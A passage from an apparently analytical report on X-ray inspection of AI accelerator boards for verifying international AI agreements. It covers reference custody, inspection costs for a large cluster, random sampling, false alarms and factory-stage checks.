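| Manufacturer | Has the design file and a record of changes | An insider or a government alters both the file and the boards |
| Buyer | Has the boards and knows their delivery history | The reference board already contains an implant |
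| Inspector | Does not rely on the party under inspection | The inspector buys a reference board from an altered batch, or doctors the images |
| Several parties jointly | No single party can change it | Every copy comes from one altered source, or a party swaps the board unseen |

A buyer checking its own equipment for signs of spying has every reason to keep an accurate reference. It can X-ray each board on arrival and compare later scans with that record, as the NSA planned to do with its library of standards. But if the buyer is itself under suspicion, as it may be under an international agreement, joint custody of the reference is better.

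Whoever holds the reference, the easiest deception is to use a reference board with the same implant as the others. The inspector should therefore choose the reference board instead of accepting one from the owner. Kütt and Glaser mention a similar precaution for warheads, in which inspectors watch as a reference warhead is randomly selected directly from a missile or other delivery system. An inspector could buy several boards from ordinary dealers without revealing their purpose, and have a laboratory take one apart. This makes it hard to prepare a special clean or altered board for the inspector, but it does not help if the factory altered every board.

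Someone could also alter the design file before the factory builds from it, so that the altered boards match it exactly. Comparing the file with an older copy held by another party would reveal the change. The argument for vintage chips applies here too, because a file that several parties stored before anyone proposed an agreement is unlikely to contain a change meant to defeat that agreement. Boards designed after the agreement would not have this protection.

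Altered image software could erase an implant from the picture or display a stored picture of a clean board. The inspector can test for a stored picture by attaching a few small metal shapes to the board just before the scan and checking that they appear in the image. But software that erases only one implant would pass this test. A second scan on a different manufacturer's machine would be a stronger check. Randomly selecting whole X-ray machines is impractical because ten would cost $6 million and each weighs several tonnes. An inspector could more easily select the computers inside them at random, or take the raw images away and compare them on a trusted computer, as the Norwegian exercise did with the glitter.

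A cheat could also swap the board after the inspection. A serial number offers little protection because someone can copy the label. Glitter seals would help, although some in the 2009 exercise began to peel off the painted walls. The accidental pattern of bubbles in a board's solder might serve as a fingerprint, but the inspector would have to X-ray the board again to check it.

### Signed archives and independent copies

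A digital signature can protect stored reference images from undetected changes. The holder's computer calculates a hash of the image file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged. Hashing suits an archive, where files should never change, but not a comparison of two separate X-rays.

A signature proves only that the file is the one the holder signed. An image of a tampered board can carry a valid signature, and a dishonest holder could later replace the image and sign the new one. To prevent this, the manufacturer, the owner and both governments could each keep a copy from the first day, so that a cheat would have to change every copy. They could also keep only the image's hash, which takes up 32 bytes in a common format, compared with about 44 gigabytes for the scan of one accelerator board. Neither method helps if the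 original was altered before the copies or hashes were made.

### The manufacturer's objection

A manufacturer can object that full board images disclose trade secrets. The images show which parts the manufacturer uses, how it arranges them and how it routes power and signals. The same problem is more serious for a warhead reference. Glaser notes that even the 12 numbers in a radiation template would be highly sensitive if they came from a real warhead.

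The objection is weaker for boards on the open market, because a competitor can buy one and X-ray it. It is stronger for custom boards that a company makes only for its own data centers, and strongest for design files. A counterfeiter with an X-ray scan would still have to reconstruct much of the wiring, but one with a stolen design file could start making copies. The file would also show an intruder where a board has room for an implant.

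One compromise is to let a machine compare the images and report only a pass or a fail, but the inspector then has to trust the machine's result. Another is for the manufacturer to keep the reference images and give the inspector a separate hash of the image for each part of the board. The inspector picks some parts at random, and the manufacturer reveals only those images. The hashes prevent the manufacturer from changing the images after learning the choice. If the scan has 63 fields of view and the inspector sees six, the chance of seeing the one that contains an implant is about 10 percent per board, though checking more boards would improve the odds.

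The parties could instead compare complete images in a jointly controlled room, on a computer with no network connection, and let no copies leave. In the 2009 exercise, the hosts issued numbered notepads and reviewed every note before the inspectors could take it out. Comparing images this way is slow, but it lets people see the evidence themselves. It suits boards better than warheads, because a leaked board image would reduce a company's lead over competitors, which is less serious than leaking a warhead design that could help another country build a bomb.

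## Inspecting every accelerator board in a governed cluster

One X-ray machine could scan every accelerator board in a large AI cluster in about two and a half weeks. Removing the boards from their racks and reinstalling them would take much longer and cost at least a thousand times as much as the scanning. Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly avoid this problem by having inspectors count chips, check wiring and examine samples.

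Under an agreement between rival governments, inspectors may also suspect the cluster's owner of altering boards, for example by adding a radio to send out undeclared results. They would therefore have to look for the owner's alterations as well as implants placed without the owner's knowledge.

### What the proposals ask of inspectors

Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on tracking where the chips are. Countries would declare their data centers and register the AI chips in them, and international inspectors would check that a random sample of the registered chips was present. Cameras and jointly monitored exits would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart also list a check for tampering, which they expect to be easy if the chips come in tamper-evident packaging.

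US export controls already require similar checks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the agency enforcing the controls, or private auditors it accredits, compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with official records. No accreditation system exists yet, and because visits are expensive, the agency would reserve them for high-risk exports.

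Serial numbers can mislead an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used nonworking replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. Switching a machine on is quicker than X-raying it, though an X-ray would also expose a replica with nothing inside.

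*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that inspectors confirm that all the hardware in a data center matches the owner's declaration and is connected as declared. Inspectors would do most of this work at the start, then return when the owner repaired or replaced something, when the other side demanded a visit, and at random. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections of the world's AI chips infeasible because there are millions of them.

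*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes how inspectors could check whether chips match their design. They would strip a random sample of chips and image them layer by layer, oversee manufacturing, or do both. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so to save time a laboratory could take 100 copies, strip each to a different layer and image them all at once. This would destroy all 100 chips, and it works only if the copies are identical, which Harack and colleagues say nobody knows how to prove.

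*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, proposes verification without in-depth inspection of processors. Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust a processor made by the other, even after inspecting it. Guards and cameras would track who enters the data center and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check the monitoring equipment and its cables, and occasionally examine samples of simple optical parts.

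*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares many governance methods, rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also discusses an auditing framework whose highest assurance level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The framework's developers did not yet consider that level feasible.

### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

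A governed cluster with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a board, would have 12,500 boards. At about two minutes per board, a production-style scan of them all would take about 420 machine-hours. Fine tomography with 15 µm voxels would need 238 fields per board. Assuming about a minute per field, each board would take four hours and the whole cluster 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years on one machine. Twenty machines could finish in three and a half months, but a single scan this fine could exceed the strictest dose limits for flash memory.

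Many newer clusters have more boards, and the boards are smaller. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, for example, holds 72 accelerators in a rack, two to a board. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators in such racks would have 50,000 accelerator boards and 12,500 trays of switches that connect the accelerators. If each accelerator board had a quarter of the area assumed for an eight-accelerator board, scanning and handling would take about 46 seconds per board, or about 640 machine-hours for all 50,000.

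Getting each board to the inspection machine is the hard part. Technicians have to shut down the server, take out the board and remove the cooling plates, which can block the X-rays. If the system is water-cooled, they also have to disconnect hoses and later test for leaks. The table uses rough assumptions for the original 12,500 boards.

| Item | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine | 90 cents per board | $11,000 |
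| Removing, refitting and testing boards | Two technicians for three hours, at $60 an hour each | 75,000 hours of work, or $4.5 million |
| Lost computing | 24 hours per board, at $3 per accelerator-hour | 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or $7.2 million |
| Accidental damage | One board in 200 ruined, at $300,000 per board | 62 boards, or $19 million |

The total is about $30 million. The damage estimate is the least certain, but even if the technicians broke nothing, their work and the downtime would cost about $12 million. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $300,000 each, the boards are worth $3.75 billion, so one full scan would cost about 0.8 percent of their value, and five annual scans about 4 percent.

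The number of technicians would also limit how fast the inspection could go. At 100 boards a day, it would take 125 days and occupy 75 technicians working eight-hour shifts, while the X-ray machine would run for less than three and a half hours a day. Less than 1 percent of the cluster would be out of service at a time, but the disruption could be much greater for a job that needs every accelerator at once.

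The X-ray machine weighs several tonnes, but installing it at the data center makes more sense than sending out thousands of boards. Transport would add days of downtime and create more chances to tamper with or swap the boards. The estimate leaves out the servers' main boards, network cards, power supplies and cables, any of which could hide a device.

### How many boards to sample

Inspectors could avoid most of this work by scanning a random sample. Let f be the fraction of boards that someone has tampered with, and s the chance that a scan detects the tampering on such a board. Solving the sampling formula for counterfeit chips for a 95 percent chance of at least one detection gives the sample size:

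n ≈ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f·s)

If 1 percent of the boards have been tampered with, inspectors need to scan 299 boards if the scan detects all tampering and 598 if it detects half. These numbers depend on the fraction of tampered boards but hardly on the size of the cluster, so 299 would also be enough for a cluster of 50,000 smaller boards.

The formula overestimates the required sample size when the sample is a large share of the cluster, because inspectors do not scan the same board twice. The table corrects for this in the rows for 1 and 10 tampered boards.

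| Tampered boards among 12,500 | Boards to scan if s = 1 | Boards to scan if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,875 | Impossible with one scan per board |
| 10 | About 3,200 | About 6,500 |
| 125 (1%) | 299 | 598 |
| 1,250 (10%) | 29 | 59 |

If one board in a cluster has been tampered with, inspectors have to scan 95 percent of the boards to have a 95 percent chance of finding it, even if a scan always detects tampering. If s, the probability that a scan of a tampered board detects the tampering, is 0.5, scanning every board once gives a 50 percent chance. A second scan helps if the first missed the tampering because of random noise, but not if the tampering is invisible to that kind of scan. For tampering designed to defeat the inspection, s could be close to zero, and even scanning every board would be unlikely to find it.

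The number of boards a cheat has to alter depends on the purpose. Harack and colleagues write that random inspection can seriously constrain schemes that require altering a lot of hardware. If a government wanted to use 5,000 accelerators for secret training and had to alter every board that carries them, it would have to alter 625 boards, or 5 percent of the cluster. A random sample of 59 boards would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered board. A spy, however, might need only one altered device to reach unencrypted data inside a group of chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against that by inspecting finished hardware.

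Sampling also makes slower scans practical. Fine tomography of 299 boards would take about 1,200 machine-hours, or ten days with five machines. Removing and refitting the boards would take about 1,800 hours of work instead of 75,000.

The sample has to be random, and neither side should be able to steer it. Each side could choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and use the sum to pick the boards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers between parties that distrust each other.

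Inspectors must also watch the chosen boards from the moment of selection. Avellar and Grunewald propose ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Their test is meant to show that a chip was already in the country, and the deadline is short enough to suggest that. It is too long for a tampering check, because the owner would have time to substitute a clean chip with a copied serial number.

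### False calls under an agreement

If 0.5 percent of genuine boards cause a false call, a full scan will flag about 62 of them. If only one board in the cluster is tampered with and the scan catches it, 62 of the 63 alarms will be false. A sample of 299 boards would produce only one or two false calls.

A rate of 0.5 percent is optimistic, since about one in 15 of the inverters that US laboratories inspected differed from its documentation for innocent reasons. Inspectors could probably reach 0.5 percent only if they had a reference for every version of the board and a complete record of the manufacturer's changes.

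A false call in a factory takes up a few minutes of someone's time, but under an international agreement it could lead one government to accuse another of cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if inspectors routinely dismiss anomalies as faults, a cheat can pass off a violation as a fault.

Cankaya wants both sides to learn the typical false alarms through testing, and to agree beforehand on how to investigate the rest. For a flagged board, the owner might first produce the manufacturer's change records. If these did not explain the difference, inspectors could scan the board on another machine and, as a last step, take it apart with both sides present. Dismantling all 62 boards would destroy nearly 500 accelerators, so the earlier steps would have to clear most of the boards.

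### At the factory, on arrival and in operation

The factory is the cheapest place to scan every board because workers there are already handling the boards and have not yet attached the cooling plates, and no running cluster has to stop. One machine could scan all 12,500 boards in about 18 days of production.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting products as they leave the factory. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked American production in Utah. This shows that rivals can accept regular X-ray inspection of what a factory ships. It is weaker evidence that X-rays would reveal a small change on a crowded circuit board, since a missile is much harder to hide.

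Factory inspection may also need the consent of a third country. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips, which makes inspection easier. But the chips then go elsewhere for further work, and inspectors would have to follow them to every plant that assembles the boards.

Inspecting boards on arrival can catch tampering in transit. This delays their use but does not interrupt a job, because the boards are not yet running anything. However, servers often arrive fully assembled, and technicians would have to dismantle them to X-ray the boards properly. Inspectors could instead check the seals on every server and X-ray only a sample. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the components of its cloud AI servers before sealing each server and activating its tamper switch. Several Apple teams then check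 the servers again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process.

Inspecting boards during operation is the most disruptive option, but earlier inspections cannot reveal changes made after installation. Inspecting boards during repairs is less disruptive because technicians have already taken them out. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing. At that rate, the example cluster would replace about 450 accelerators a year. If each was on a different board, scanning all the repaired boards would take only 15 machine-hours a year. Random checks would still be necessary, since an owner could avoid sending a tampered board for repair.

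Frequent repairs also make custody harder to maintain. A factory scan is useful later only if the board in the rack is the one inspectors scanned and nobody has altered it since. Inspectors therefore need seals, an identifier that is hard to copy, and a record of everyone who opened the server. They also have to account for replacement parts, since a part that has been tampered with could be installed in a cluster that was clean at the start.

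If the cameras fail overnight, inspectors can no longer rely on the factory scan for any board that someone could have reached. Good access records can reduce the number of boards they need to rescan. If the records show that intruders could have reached only ten GB200-type racks, inspectors need to rescan 360 accelerator boards instead of 50,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its inspections with around-the-clock surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require checks on how countries use AI chips, cites this practice.

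These measures cover only clusters that inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

### Full inspection, sampling or other checks

Inspecting every board makes the most sense when one altered board could do serious harm. It also gives each board its own reference image for later scans. Full inspection costs little at the factory but millions of dollars in a running cluster. Even with every board scanned, a method that detects half of all tampering would have an even chance of missing a single altered board.

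Sampling relies more on deterrence. Cankaya borrows the principle from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a government alters ten boards, and inspectors scan a random 299 with a method that always detects the tampering. The chance of catching it is about 21 percent. If the inspectors draw a new sample every three months, the chance rises to nearly 95 percent after three years. A government that would lose a valuable agreement might find even a 21 percent risk too high, but one that expected a decisive advantage within a few months might accept it.

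Electronic checks could replace some physical inspection. Many AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity and sign a statement of what software they are running. An inspector can repeat this process, called attestation, every few seconds without touching the hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can protect their keys from a capable government. Attestation might also miss an extra part soldered beside the chip, because it covers only the chip and its software.

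Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that does not require trusting the accelerators. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes of all the data passing through. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the data behind some of them and have a secure facility check it against the rules. A tampered board could still do forbidden work, but sending the results out through the monitored cables undetected would be hard. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

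Such a system would change what inspectors look for on the boards, because a cheat would need another way to get data out, such as a radio. Cankaya proposes installing sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. A quick X-ray scan could also reveal added radios and antennas before anyone switched them on, though a transmitter hidden within an ordinary chip would be much harder to find.

The most careful hardware checks could then focus on the monitoring devices, which are fewer and simpler than the accelerators. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may be able to buy their own equipment from suppliers they trust, and compare results from devices made by different suppliers. But many of the technologies they survey have not yet been built or properly tested against attack. An agreement signed soon would have to rely more on guards, seals and random inspections.
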